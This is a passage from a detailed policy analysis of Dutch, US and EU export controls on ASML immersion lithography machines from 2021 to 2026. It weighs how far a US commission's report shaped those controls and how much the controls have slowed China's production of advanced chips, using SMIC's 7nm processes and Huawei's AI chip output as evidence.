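SemiAnalysis had advised regulators to look at overlay, because multipatterning depends on it. Suppose a fab wants lines 20nm wide with 20nm gaps, and prints every second line in a separate pass. If the second pass lands 1.5nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 21.5nm and 18.5nm. With the older machine's error of 2.4nm, they alternate between 22.4nm and 17.6nm. The older machine spaces the lines less evenly, and more of its chips may fail, but it can still print the pattern. An overlay limit therefore gives officials a clear number to check, but exceeding it doesn't make advanced chips impossible.

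The Dutch limit supplied the measurable test that the commission's proposal had lacked. But the commission wanted to restrict machines that could make 16nm chips, and the 1.50nm limit was too strict to cover all of them. The 16nm node dates from 2014 and the NXT:2000i only from 2018, so chipmakers had been making 16nm chips on earlier immersion machines for years.

The rule also covered certain machines for deposition and for growing crystal layers, which affected ASM International. It extended to EUV pellicles (the thin membranes that protect a photomask), specially designed parts for the listed equipment, and the software and technical knowledge needed to use that equipment. The ministry expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that.

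The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the measure "country-neutral" and quotes the minister as wanting to avoid "unnecessary disruption to the global manufacture of chips". But Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* calls it "no secret" that the government was likely to turn down applications for Chinese customers. It also cites a Reuters report that the United States was not satisfied with the Dutch limits.

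### Washington restricts the older machines

On 17 October 2023 BIS published a rule that covered some of the immersion machines the Dutch had left out. It did this by changing the de minimis rule, which had not helped the US block the EUV sale a few years earlier. BIS cut the threshold from 25% to zero for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50nm and up to 2.40nm if they were going to a fab that made advanced logic chips, so any controlled American content brought such a sale under US law.

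The change restricted sales to China of two ASML models, the NXT:1970i and the NXT:1980i, but did not stop all of those sales. ASML said in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the restrictions applied only to a limited number of advanced fabs. A Chinese fab making 28nm chips could still buy either model if no other American control covered the sale.

According to the same ASML statement, from 1 January 2024, the Dutch government had used its own rule to license some shipments of newer immersion machines, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, to China during 2023. It then partly revoked that licence, which affected a small number of customers. ASML had already warned Chinese customers not to expect the newer models from 2024, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. The Dutch seem to have moved within a few months from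 approving some sales of these machines to refusing them, without announcing a general policy.

For most of the next year, ASML needed Dutch licences to sell its best immersion machines and US licences to sell some older ones. This arrangement ended on 7 September 2024, when the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to machines with an overlay of up to 2.40nm, the upper limit BIS was using.

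The American requirement then stopped applying, because the October 2023 BIS rule exempts a machine from the zero threshold if the country exporting it has put it on its own control list. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) cites this exemption to explain why the company would now apply to the Dutch government for export licenses for both models.

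Reinette Klever, by then the Dutch trade minister, said she made the decision "for our safety", because technological developments had made exports of these machines riskier. The amendment, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), gives a similar reason, that the machines could help produce chips for advanced military uses. China's commerce ministry blamed American coercion, as van Gerven (2024) reported in *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*.

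The Dutch also had a plainer motive, since the change gave them back control over a Dutch company's exports and let ASML send all its applications to one government again. ASML expected no effect on its earnings, according to Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government*, and the ministry expected only nine extra applications at first and five a year afterwards. These figures suggest that the main change was who made the decisions, but they do not show how many machines were involved, since one licence can cover several machines and customers.

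### From national lists to a European one

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended its controls again, to foreign machines that contain any American chips. The rule could have covered most Dutch and Japanese sales to the targeted Chinese fabs, but BIS exempted both countries. BIS did not exempt South Korea, although Allen and Goldston wrote that it might gain an exemption later by adopting equivalent controls.

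The commission had left open what Washington would do if an ally refused to join, and the rules of 2023 and 2024 settled it. BIS would make the licensing decisions unless the ally controlled the machines itself, in which case the ally could make its own. This gave allies a good reason to match the American lists, but less reason to refuse as many applications as BIS would have, because the 2023 exception required only that a machine be on the ally's list.

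Six weeks after the American rule, the Dutch published a longer list of their own, which took effect on 1 April 2025. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) attributes the additions to new technological insights and does not mention the United States. They include:

- inspection machines that can find defects of 21nm or smaller on patterned wafers
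- machines that measure overlay to within 0.5nm, if they have certain other features
- several kinds of deposition and cleaning machine
- software that uses computer models to improve the patterns on photomasks for deep ultraviolet lithography
- equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by 1% or more

The last of these is a very low threshold. If a machine exposes 250 wafers an hour, an upgrade that adds three more needs a licence. The software matters too, because better photomask patterns can help a fab get finer results from machines it already owns. These additions brought the Dutch controls closer to the commission's broad category of "high-end" equipment.

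In September 2025 the European Commission added the newer immersion machines to the European Union's common control list, effective 15 November. The Dutch requirement had applied only to exports from the Netherlands to places outside the EU. Every member state must now require a licence for these machines. In early 2023 CSIS had reported an argument that the Dutch would want an EU-wide requirement because it would reduce the risk of China retaliating against them alone. The older NXT:1980i class stayed on the Dutch national list, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025).

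In 2026 Dutch ministers mostly defended these arrangements. In June the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*. That week the Dutch government was also lobbying in Washington against the MATCH Act, a bill that would push allies towards stricter controls.

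### One machine under each set of rules

The NXT:1980i is near the bottom of ASML's immersion range, but ASML's brochure recommends it for multiple patterning and calls it a "cost-effective solution for advanced nodes", as Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines* noted. The commission's proposal would therefore have covered it, whether the commission meant all immersion machines or only those that could make 16nm chips.

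| Date | Who had to license an NXT:1980i | For which buyers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021, as proposed | The Netherlands, with refusal as the default | All buyers in China |
| March 2021, in practice | Nobody, unless the machine was subject to US law | If it was, SMIC and other companies on the Entity List |
| October 2022 | Nobody, unless the machine was subject to US law | If it was, advanced fabs in China as well as listed companies |
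| September 2023 | No change, because its overlay was above the Dutch limit of 1.50nm | As before |
| After the US rule of October 2023 | The United States | Fabs in China making advanced logic chips |
| 7 September 2024 | The Netherlands, case by case | All buyers outside the EU |
| December 2024 | The Netherlands, which BIS exempted from its new rule | All buyers outside the EU |
| April 2025 | The Netherlands, which now also licensed upgrades that raised output by 1% | All buyers outside the EU |
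| November 2025 | The Netherlands, still under its national list | All buyers outside the EU |

Until late 2023, if ASML was right about the reach of US law, it could sell this machine to almost any Chinese fab without asking a government. From September 2024 it needed Dutch permission to sell it to any Chinese fab, including those that made simple chips. The Dutch requirement was then as broad as the commission had wanted, three and a half years after its report, but the commission had also wanted permission to be refused.

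### Case-by-case review instead of refusal

The Dutch have refused to allow exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, which matches the commission's proposal. In July 2026 the trade minister told parliament that the Dutch authorities saw no grounds for enforcement action over American concerns that EUV technology had reached China. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, declined to discuss what the United States might have told the government.

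The Dutch rejected the commission's central idea for immersion machines, at least in public. Dutch policy is to judge each application on its merits, and an export control "is not an export ban", Sjoerdsma (2026) wrote in Dutch in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*. The minister called the approach "surgical" and said it was meant to prevent undesirable uses.

If a Chinese fab that makes 28nm chips for cars wants an NXT:1980i, officials applying a presumption of denial would normally refuse. Under the Dutch policy, officials ask who will use the machine and what for, and they can approve the sale if the answers satisfy them. This restricts ordinary trade less, but it depends on the answers remaining true. The Dutch can attach conditions to a licence and revoke it later, but revoking it doesn't recover a machine that has already been exported.

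The difference between the two policies may be smaller for the newest machines. A government that reviews each application separately can still refuse them all, and the Dutch seem to have done this with EUV machines and, from 2024, with the best immersion models. The policy has probably made a difference for the older models. ASML earned a third of its revenue in China in 2025, which would be hard to explain if the Dutch had been refusing all immersion machines. However, that figure also includes dry machines and servicing.

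Servicing is another gap, although the commission had counted on repairs becoming difficult. The Dutch lists cover specially designed parts, so ASML may need a licence to send a spare part for a controlled machine. But the Dutch did not follow BIS in restricting engineers' work at advanced fabs. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) counts more than 300 ASML machines operating in China and treats a ban on servicing them as something the American bill would introduce. SemiAnalysis had warned about the servicing gap in early 2023, when it estimated that SMIC alone had over a hundred deep ultraviolet machines. It also warned that the January understanding seemed to leave out photoresist, which comes mostly from Japan.

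### Were the allies short of legal powers or of will?

The Netherlands and Japan could add machines to a control list without the new laws that the commission had urged allies to pass. Japan used a 1949 act. The Dutch could use either of two provisions in the EU's regulation on dual-use goods. Article 4 lets a member state require a licence for unlisted goods that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction. Article 9 lets it control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights, if it notifies the European Commission.

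CSIS expected the Dutch to use Article 4, and suspected that BIS had written so much about nuclear weapons in the October 2022 rule partly to remind them that they could use it. The Dutch chose Article 9 instead, which suited a general list better because they did not have to connect each sale to a weapons programme. Article 9 may also have shaped how they justified the controls, because a wish to stay ahead of China, the commission's main reason, is harder to present as a matter of public security. Schreinemacher's letter had included technological leadership among its aims, but the published rule mentions only weapons and longer-term risks to the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

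The allies' powers were much weaker in other areas. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, told the Senate in February 2023 that the January understanding would leave three gaps. Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help advanced Chinese fabs. Neither government would have anything like the Entity List for Chinese chip companies. And Dutch and Japanese firms could still supply goods for building chipmaking equipment in China, which American firms could not do.

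Some of these gaps came from the law. Allen and Goldston found that EU countries cannot use export controls to restrict sales to named companies and have to use sanctions instead. Japan keeps a list of restricted customers, but only for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Allied governments already have the power to restrict services connected with weapons of mass destruction, as the United States does, but they don't accept the American interpretation that this power covers helping to make advanced chips.

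The presumption of denial is harder to classify. Sjoerdsma told parliament that case-by-case review and country neutrality follow from the EU regulation. CSIS had argued in 2023 that the Dutch cabinet could adopt a presumption of denial without a vote in parliament or Brussels. The regulation may well rule out a formal policy of refusing one country's buyers, but the Dutch have kept every EUV machine out of China under the same law, so it can't be what stops them from refusing more immersion machines.

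Allen and Goldston also conclude that a lack of legal powers cannot fully explain the allies' slowness. Both governments announced their controls in March 2023 but took another four to six months to bring them into force, and Chinese fabs bought heavily from both countries in the meantime. Allen and Goldston leave open whether poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will was to blame. Reluctance to hurt important domestic firms, which the commission had foreseen, seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the lack of legal powers.

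The Dutch do not want one American power, which is to apply export laws in other countries. In June 2026 Sjoerdsma repeated that the Netherlands opposes such laws and that every country is responsible for its own export controls. In November the minister told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" over ASML's sales, as Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

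## Did the commission's report bring the controls about?

The October 2022 rules came out 19 months after the commission's final report and resembled its proposal in several ways. Officials may have followed the commission's advice, reached the same policy from the same research, or extended what the Trump administration had begun.

If the commission influenced the controls, there should be some sign of it. Officials might have cited the report, or copied wording and numbers that nobody else was using. People who worked on the report might have gone on to write the rules. The government might have taken the steps the commission laid out, in roughly the same order. The evidence that people who worked on the report went on to write the rules is fairly strong, and the evidence for the other signs is weak.

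### From the commission and CSET to the White House

Two detailed accounts describe how the Biden administration made the controls. The Wire China, a news magazine, interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials for a September 2025 article. The Carnegie Endowment's *Implementing the Biden Administration’s China Strategy* (2026) adds more interviews. Both rely heavily on anonymous officials, many of whom wanted the controls, and Carnegie's account takes some of its points from The Wire China, so they are not fully independent.

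Both accounts give the leading role to the technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy. Several of the people involved had come from the commission or from CSET.

| Person | Earlier role | Role in the Biden administration |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Commissioner and director of CSET | Deputy assistant to the President for technology and national security |
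| Tarun Chhabra | CSET | NSC senior director for technology and national security |
| Saif Khan | CSET, where he wrote research that the commission cited | NSC director for technology and national security |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET | White House technology adviser |
| Chris McGuire | The commission's director for research and analysis | NSC technology staff, as deputy senior director from 2022 to 2024 |

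McGuire is the most direct link between the commission and the controls. The commission had ranked controls on chipmaking equipment above controls on any other part of AI, in a passage that the law firm Wiley quotes in *AI Technology Is in the Crosshairs of National Security Restrictions*. According to the Carnegie Endowment, McGuire, Chhabra and the NSC's international economics staff then led the government's search for chokepoints in the chip supply chain and for laws to exploit them. *Chris McGuire*, his staff biography at the Council on Foreign Relations, credits him with having "crafted and implemented" all of the administration's chip export controls, though such biographies tend to be generous. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy, and Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, also called Jake Sullivan,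 the national security adviser, an architect of it.

Of the five people in the table, only McGuire and Matheny had worked for the commission, and Matheny was running CSET at the same time. Khan, Chhabra and Buchanan link the controls to CSET, and would have done so even if the commission had never existed. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were "the two most influential" outside institutions working on such policies. He gives both strong credit, but his remark doesn't show how to divide it between them.

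### Work that began before the final report

According to The Wire China, the future officials received instructions to begin work on equipment controls "as early as the transition", which ended when President Biden took office on 20 January 2021. The commission published its final report on 1 March, too late to have started that work.

The commission's earlier publications could still have had an effect, since anyone working on the subject could by then have read its detailed July 2020 recommendations.

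The plan then moved faster inside the White House than outside it. By the summer of 2021, the most senior security officials had approved an internal strategy paper on technology, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and a first plan for the controls was ready by late 2021. An anecdote in The Wire China supports that date. Two people recalled that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party that year why the government would not use the foreign direct product rule against Russia if it was planning to use it against China. Biden had approved the China controls by early 2022.

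In this account, the planning started with equipment and later extended to AI chips. That order fits the commission's priorities, but it fits CSET's equally well.

The delay came largely from disagreement between departments. Treasury officials thought that China would catch up anyway, and that the United States would have more leverage if China kept depending on American technology. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, tended to agree. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments wanted tighter limits, and Biden sided with them. The commission had wanted Chinese companies to be able to keep buying American AI chips, so its published advice on chips was closer to the Treasury's position than to the NSC's. If NSC staff had been following the report, they would have had to ignore that advice.

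The Carnegie Endowment answers the Treasury's argument with research by CSET and the commission, which both argued that China would find it very hard to build its own equipment. But the endnote for that passage cites an interview with a former official, an article by Carrick Flynn of CSET, and The Wire China, not the commission's report.

Sullivan knew the commission. In July 2021, around the time of the internal strategy paper, he spoke at its technology summit about rivals who dominate critical supply chains and use them to coerce others. In September 2022, he opened his speech on the new aim of export controls by congratulating the commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, on a report. Both appearances show that the commission's leaders had access to the White House, but Sullivan's polite remarks to his hosts are weak evidence that the policy came from them.

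### Shared words and numbers

The commission's phrase "presumptive denial" is close to BIS's standard term, "presumption of denial", which BIS had already used when it listed SMIC in December 2020. The similar wording is therefore weak evidence that the report led to the controls.

BIS had drawn the line for SMIC at 10nm, and somebody later moved it to 16nm. The commission is one possible source of the new threshold. But Khan had also studied a 16nm threshold, and Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Michael McCaul had asked the Trump administration for one. The change to fin-shaped transistors also made that generation a natural place to draw the line, so someone could have chosen it without reading any of these sources.

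The ideas more distinctive to the commission are a better test of its influence. It proposed certificates for AI chip sales and a goal of a two-generation lead, but BIS required licences instead of certificates, and Sullivan publicly rejected the goal.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials gave up on a fixed lead because they expected that China could soon match the computing power of the newest chips by combining many older ones. If, hypothetically, an older chip did a third of the work of a new one, a developer who could afford the electricity could use three. A two-generation gap therefore raises the cost of training an AI system without limiting its size. Carnegie supports this argument with an interview and a 2020 paper by Khan, so even where the administration departed from the commission, its reasoning can be traced to CSET.

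### The executive order and the supply chain review

President Biden does not appear to have issued the commission's draft executive order. The Congressional Research Service and the Carnegie Endowment both describe an August 2023 order on Chinese technology, but it restricts American investment in China, while the commission's draft was mainly about export controls.

The administration also followed a very different process from the one in the draft, which called for a task force and outside advisers. A small group at the NSC developed the controls in relative secrecy, so that China would not learn how large they were. The commission had wanted allied officials to meet within 180 days. The closest thing to that meeting came in January 2023, 22 months after the commission's report, when Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately.

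The administration's first steps were closer to the commission's plan than the final result suggests. It spent months negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan before October 2022, according to The Wire China, and both were reluctant. Officials seem to have tried to bring the allies in first and then lost patience. Nvidia was preparing full production of its H100, then its most powerful AI chip, and officials wanted controls in place before Chinese companies could buy it. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said in October that the United States was willing to go alone "as a down payment" while the talks continued.

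The White House supply chain review of June 2021 came closest to an early public endorsement of the commission's proposal. Like the commission, it favoured targeted controls on chipmaking equipment. But Biden had ordered the review on 24 February, five days before the commission published its report, and by June several of CSET's researchers were working in the White House. The toolmakers' trade group had also been asking for controls coordinated with allies. The review's recommendation was general enough to have come from the commission, the CSET researchers or the trade group.

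### Pressure from Congress

The clearest use of the report was in Rubio and McCaul's March 2021 letter to Raimondo, which cited the commission's recommendation. They had already asked for the 16nm threshold, so the commission had not changed their minds. But its report gave them the support of a body Congress had created, which probably helped them argue with a new administration. Neither The Wire China nor the Carnegie Endowment traces the later decision to the letter.

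Other members of Congress wanted equipment controls for their own reasons. At a 2022 hearing, Representative Steve Chabot of Ohio asked Estevez about restricting exports of chipmaking tools because Chinese buyers were taking so many of them, according to Coalition for Prosperous America's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Talks China Export Controls, CHIPS Act*. Intel was planning a fab near Columbus, and Chabot did not want Ohio workers to have to wait for tools while Chinese chipmakers got theirs first.

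McCaul later credited the Trump administration instead. In remarks to a House committee, reproduced in his office's *McCaul Advocates Stronger Export Controls*, he called that administration's agreement with the allies "ironclad" and said the Biden administration had tried to build on it. "Ironclad" is too strong, since the Dutch had not announced a general policy.

### Continuity with the Trump administration

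McCaul's broader point is harder to dismiss, because McGuire has made it too. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a House subcommittee that the Biden administration saw the effect of Trump's equipment controls and decided to expand them. One example of that effect was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that nearly went out of business after the United States put it on the Entity List in 2018. McGuire mentioned having worked for the commission but did not credit it with the Biden administration's decision. The omission is significant because few people had more reason to credit the commission, but McGuire may also have had reason to praise Trump's policies before a Republican-led House.

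In an interview with The Wire China, McGuire credited both researchers outside the government, who "realized we had a chokepoint", and the Trump administration, which showed that the United States had the legal tools to exploit it. Some staff also served under both Trump and Biden. Thomas Krueger worked on export controls at the NSC from 2020 to 2022, and his CNAS staff biography, *Thomas Krueger*, lists policies on emerging technologies among his main achievements.

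Continuity with the first Trump administration's policy explains the Biden administration's choice of tools better than it explains the design of its controls. The Congressional Research Service describes the first Trump administration's approach as mostly "actor-based", because it relied on the Entity List. The Biden administration put more weight on controls that covered a technology or the whole of China. Such controls were new for chipmaking equipment, apart from EUV machines, and the commission and CSET had been asking for them.

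### The 7nm chip from SMIC

In July 2022 the research firm TechInsights reported that SMIC had made a 7nm chip, which buyers used for mining bitcoin. This was embarrassing for the US government, which had set its limit for SMIC at 10nm. The timing suggests that the discovery may have contributed to the new restrictions that American toolmakers disclosed that same month.

But Biden had approved the controls months earlier, so the chip cannot explain why officials wanted them, though it may have added to the urgency. The officials who spoke to the Carnegie Endowment instead attributed the final timing to China's military response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August. One said that it "enabled us to pull the trigger".

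### How much credit the commission deserves

CSET's influence is the strongest alternative explanation for the controls. The commission drew on research by CSET's Khan, who then joined the staff that planned the controls, so the report and the rules would have looked alike even if no official had read the report.

The commission probably still made some difference. It gave McGuire a place to work on the problem before he joined the NSC, and it turned a think tank's argument into the unanimous advice of a public body. The final report probably had less influence than the people who worked on the commission, because planning for the controls had begun before it came out and the administration dropped several of its more distinctive ideas.

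No public source settles how much the commission mattered. The 2021 strategy paper might, if it shows which research its writers used, but it remains internal. The administration would probably have restricted chipmaking equipment without the commission, because Khan and Chhabra would still have been at the NSC with the same research and legal tools. The same rules seem less likely to have emerged without CSET than without the commission.

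## Has China been held back in making advanced chips?

The commission predicted that its controls would slow China's efforts to make 7nm and 5nm chips "at scale". It also predicted that they would cut production on existing lines at 16nm and below, because Chinese fabs would struggle to repair and replace their machines. By late 2026 the first prediction looks about half right. SMIC makes 7nm-class chips in quantity, but it has no process in production that matches the 5nm process TSMC had in 2020. There is almost no sign of the predicted cut in production on existing lines. Neither result fully tests the commission's predictions, because it assumed that the allies would refuse to sell China immersion machines, and they went on selling them for most of the period.

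### What China bought while the controls were partial

The best sales figures come from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which reported in October 2025 after an 11-month investigation of the industry. Five companies with an estimated 80 to 85% of the world market (Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron) gave it data for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The committee assumed the data was accurate and did not look for illegal sales. Its totals are approximate because the companies' fiscal years end at different times. The committee wanted tighter controls, but the companies had no reason to exaggerate their Chinese business.

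Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, up 66% from 2022 and equal to 39% of the companies' revenue. China bought 26% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. After the Dutch restricted the newest models, Chinese customers kept buying immersion machines but switched to an older model. Their orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled in a year.

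These figures do not show how much of the buying was stockpiling. China was also building many fabs for older chips, which use the same machines. The committee suspected that some of the NXT:1980i machines ended up on advanced lines, but it did not document a case.

Lists of restricted companies reduced American sales to the companies on them. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American firms' sales to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list fell by 56%, to $786 million. In 2024 Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion of equipment and ASML sold them $2.98 billion. New Chinese customers also appeared. Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, but its sales to all the companies that Washington had restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee thought newer firms might have been standing in for the restricted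 ones.

SMIC could also still get American equipment. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. Another toolmaker applied for 66, of which BIS approved 39 and denied five. BIS approved a little over half of all the applications, but among those it decided, it approved 83% of the first toolmaker's and 89% of the second's. The data did not specify the items, and the committee thought they were very likely not advanced equipment. The licences show how lenient the 2020 listing was, but they are not evidence that Washington approved tools for making 7nm chips.

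### Three versions of 7nm

SMIC has put three advanced processes into production, called N+1, N+2 and N+3. The 7nm bitcoin chip that came to light in July 2022 used N+1. N+2 followed in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, a Huawei phone processor. N+2 is reputedly a close copy of TSMC's first 7nm process, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. N+3 arrived in late 2025 in another Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030.

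The two firms that took apart a chip made with SMIC's N+3 process do not count the process as 5nm, though some commentators do. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* calls it "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a SemiAnalysis teardown, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) class it as a third-generation 7nm process. They measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 108 million for N6, TSMC's improved version of 7nm. They think a future N+4 could reach about 138 million, which would match TSMC's 5nm.

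N+3 and N6 make a useful comparison, because they have similar densities but only TSMC could buy whatever equipment it liked. The finest wires in N+3 are 32.5nm apart, which is tighter than an immersion machine can manage by halving the pitch once, so SMIC has to halve it twice. It makes the fins of its transistors the same way, starting with lines 128nm apart and ending with fins 32nm apart. The finest wires in N6 are about 40nm apart, so TSMC can manage with one halving. (SMIC's 32.5nm is also tighter than the 36nm in Intel's latest laptop chips, but that compares a single layer. Intel's process can still fit about 60% more transistors into the same area.)

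The extra passes cost money and spoil chips, though SMIC does not publish its yields. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that a 5nm process at SMIC costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. The report does not specify whether the premium applies to each wafer or each working chip. If each wafer costs 45% more and only 20% of its chips work, against an assumed 80% at TSMC, each working chip costs nearly six times as much.

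Huawei's phones show the delay. TSMC made the company's 2020 flagship processor on its 5nm process. Five years later, the Kirin 9030 used a less dense process from SMIC and performed about as well as three-year-old Android flagships. Ahmad and Wagner attribute part of that lag to Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's process.

SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Controls aimed at SMIC alone will matter less if other fabs learn to run these processes.

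### How many AI chips does Huawei make?

The commission cared about advanced chips mainly because of AI, and Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. In December 2025, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* collected several estimates of Huawei's AI chip output and added two forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, has since published newer figures.

| Who made the estimate | Year | Finished Ascend chips |
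|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 |
| McGuire, middle case | 2026 | 1 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million |

The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four, partly because they count different things. The Select Committee describes the Commerce figure as covering chips that Huawei made "indigenously", but much of Huawei's 2025 output was not made that way. According to McGuire, TSMC produced nearly three million Ascend dies (the bare pieces of silicon that go into a chip) in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US rules. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, contains two dies, so that supply would be enough for nearly 1.5 million chips. Huawei could in principle have built all 800,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate without any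 dies from SMIC.

Counting dies as chips can double an estimate. Huawei's internal projections also combine dies in inventory with new production and include assumptions about yield, according to a news report that IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society, reproduced on its blog.

The analysts also disagree about memory. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory dies and placed beside the processor. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese firms made very little of it. Estimates of Huawei's output therefore depend on guesses about how much foreign memory it had stockpiled or smuggled. The Select Committee cites one estimate of 800,000 chips in 2025, falling to about 300,000 in 2026 if the memory shortage continued.

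Epoch AI expects growth instead, because it thinks Huawei has found a way around part of the shortage. In its forecast, half of the 1.5 million chips for 2026 are a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses slower and more plentiful memory. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use up the remaining foreign memory, and 320,000 are a faster version of the 950 with Chinese or smuggled high-bandwidth memory. Huawei also expects growth, with about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

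Even so, Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI measures both companies' production in equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. McGuire helped write the controls, so he has an interest in showing that they work, but even in his high estimate, which is generous to Huawei, he projects that its share will fall from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

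The share of this gap that comes from equipment controls is harder to determine. If Epoch AI is right that memory is the bottleneck, the most direct cause is a memory export restriction that the commission never proposed. Equipment controls still contribute, because they make it harder for Chinese firms to produce the memory themselves and for SMIC to make denser processors.

### What the immersion machines could print

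Fedasiuk and Torres argue that Chinese fabs already own enough immersion machines to print far more AI processors than Huawei now sells. They estimate that China bought about 90, or 70%, of the 129 immersion machines ASML sold in 2024. Each machine can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million a year if it never stops. They conclude that the machines China bought in that one year could sustain production of "several million" 7nm-class wafers.

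The arithmetic holds up. Ninety machines could make about 216 million exposures a year. At the 34 lithography steps that ASML once gave for a 7nm chip made with immersion machines, that is enough for about 6.4 million wafers. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 steps, with a dozen or so repeated two to four times. At roughly 100 exposures per wafer, the total falls to about 2.2 million. (The higher count probably includes coarse layers that a fab can print on older, dry machines.)

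But this is a ceiling, and actual capacity seems to be much lower. SemiAnalysis estimated, conservatively by its own account, that SMIC's total capacity at 7nm and below would be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The 2026 figure is 720,000 a year, between a third and a ninth of what the AEI figures imply for a single year's purchases. The AEI calculation assumes that all 90 machines print 7nm chips nonstop and that the fabs have enough etching, deposition and inspection equipment to keep up. Many of the machines are surely making older chips.

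The correction doesn't change the main conclusion, though. Fedasiuk and Torres say Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies. About 140 dies the size of the Ascend 950's fit on a wafer, so a 20% yield gives 28 good dies per wafer. Huawei would then need about 57,000 wafers, or 8% of SMIC's estimated capacity for the year.

That result is hard to reconcile with industry reports. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's "limited" capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought its next training chip forward by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Phone processors use some of the same capacity, which may explain part of the shortage. Or SMIC's actual output may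 be well below the SemiAnalysis estimate. The Select Committee found only "limited expansion" in China's advanced logic capacity since 2020.

### Did the older lines wear out?

SMIC's output shows no clear sign of the decline that should have appeared by now if its machines were wearing out faster than it could repair them. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reported that the company had its first $3 billion quarter in the spring of 2026, ran at 93.7% of capacity and told customers to expect higher prices. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, from the state-run Global Times, reported record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter. These figures cover all of SMIC's fabs, most of which make older chips, so they could hide trouble on the advanced lines. But SMIC also brought N+2 and N+3 into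 production after American engineers left its advanced fabs in October 2022, which would have been difficult if the equipment there was failing.

The commission's mechanism has mostly not been tried, because ASML still services its machines in China. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) cites an industry expert who says ASML's machines need the company's maintenance about every six months. CNAS concludes that without this maintenance, China's immersion lithography machines would degrade significantly within a year, while Khan had thought it could take years. CNAS's timetable is uncertain because it relies on one expert and CNAS was arguing for a servicing ban. Still, continued servicing is a good explanation for why the machines have kept running.

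### How far behind is China?

The commission wanted a lead of two generations. Whether the United States and its allies have one depends on what is being counted.

| Measure | China | Leading companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest node in production, 2026 | 7nm (SMIC) | 2nm (TSMC) | Three generations |
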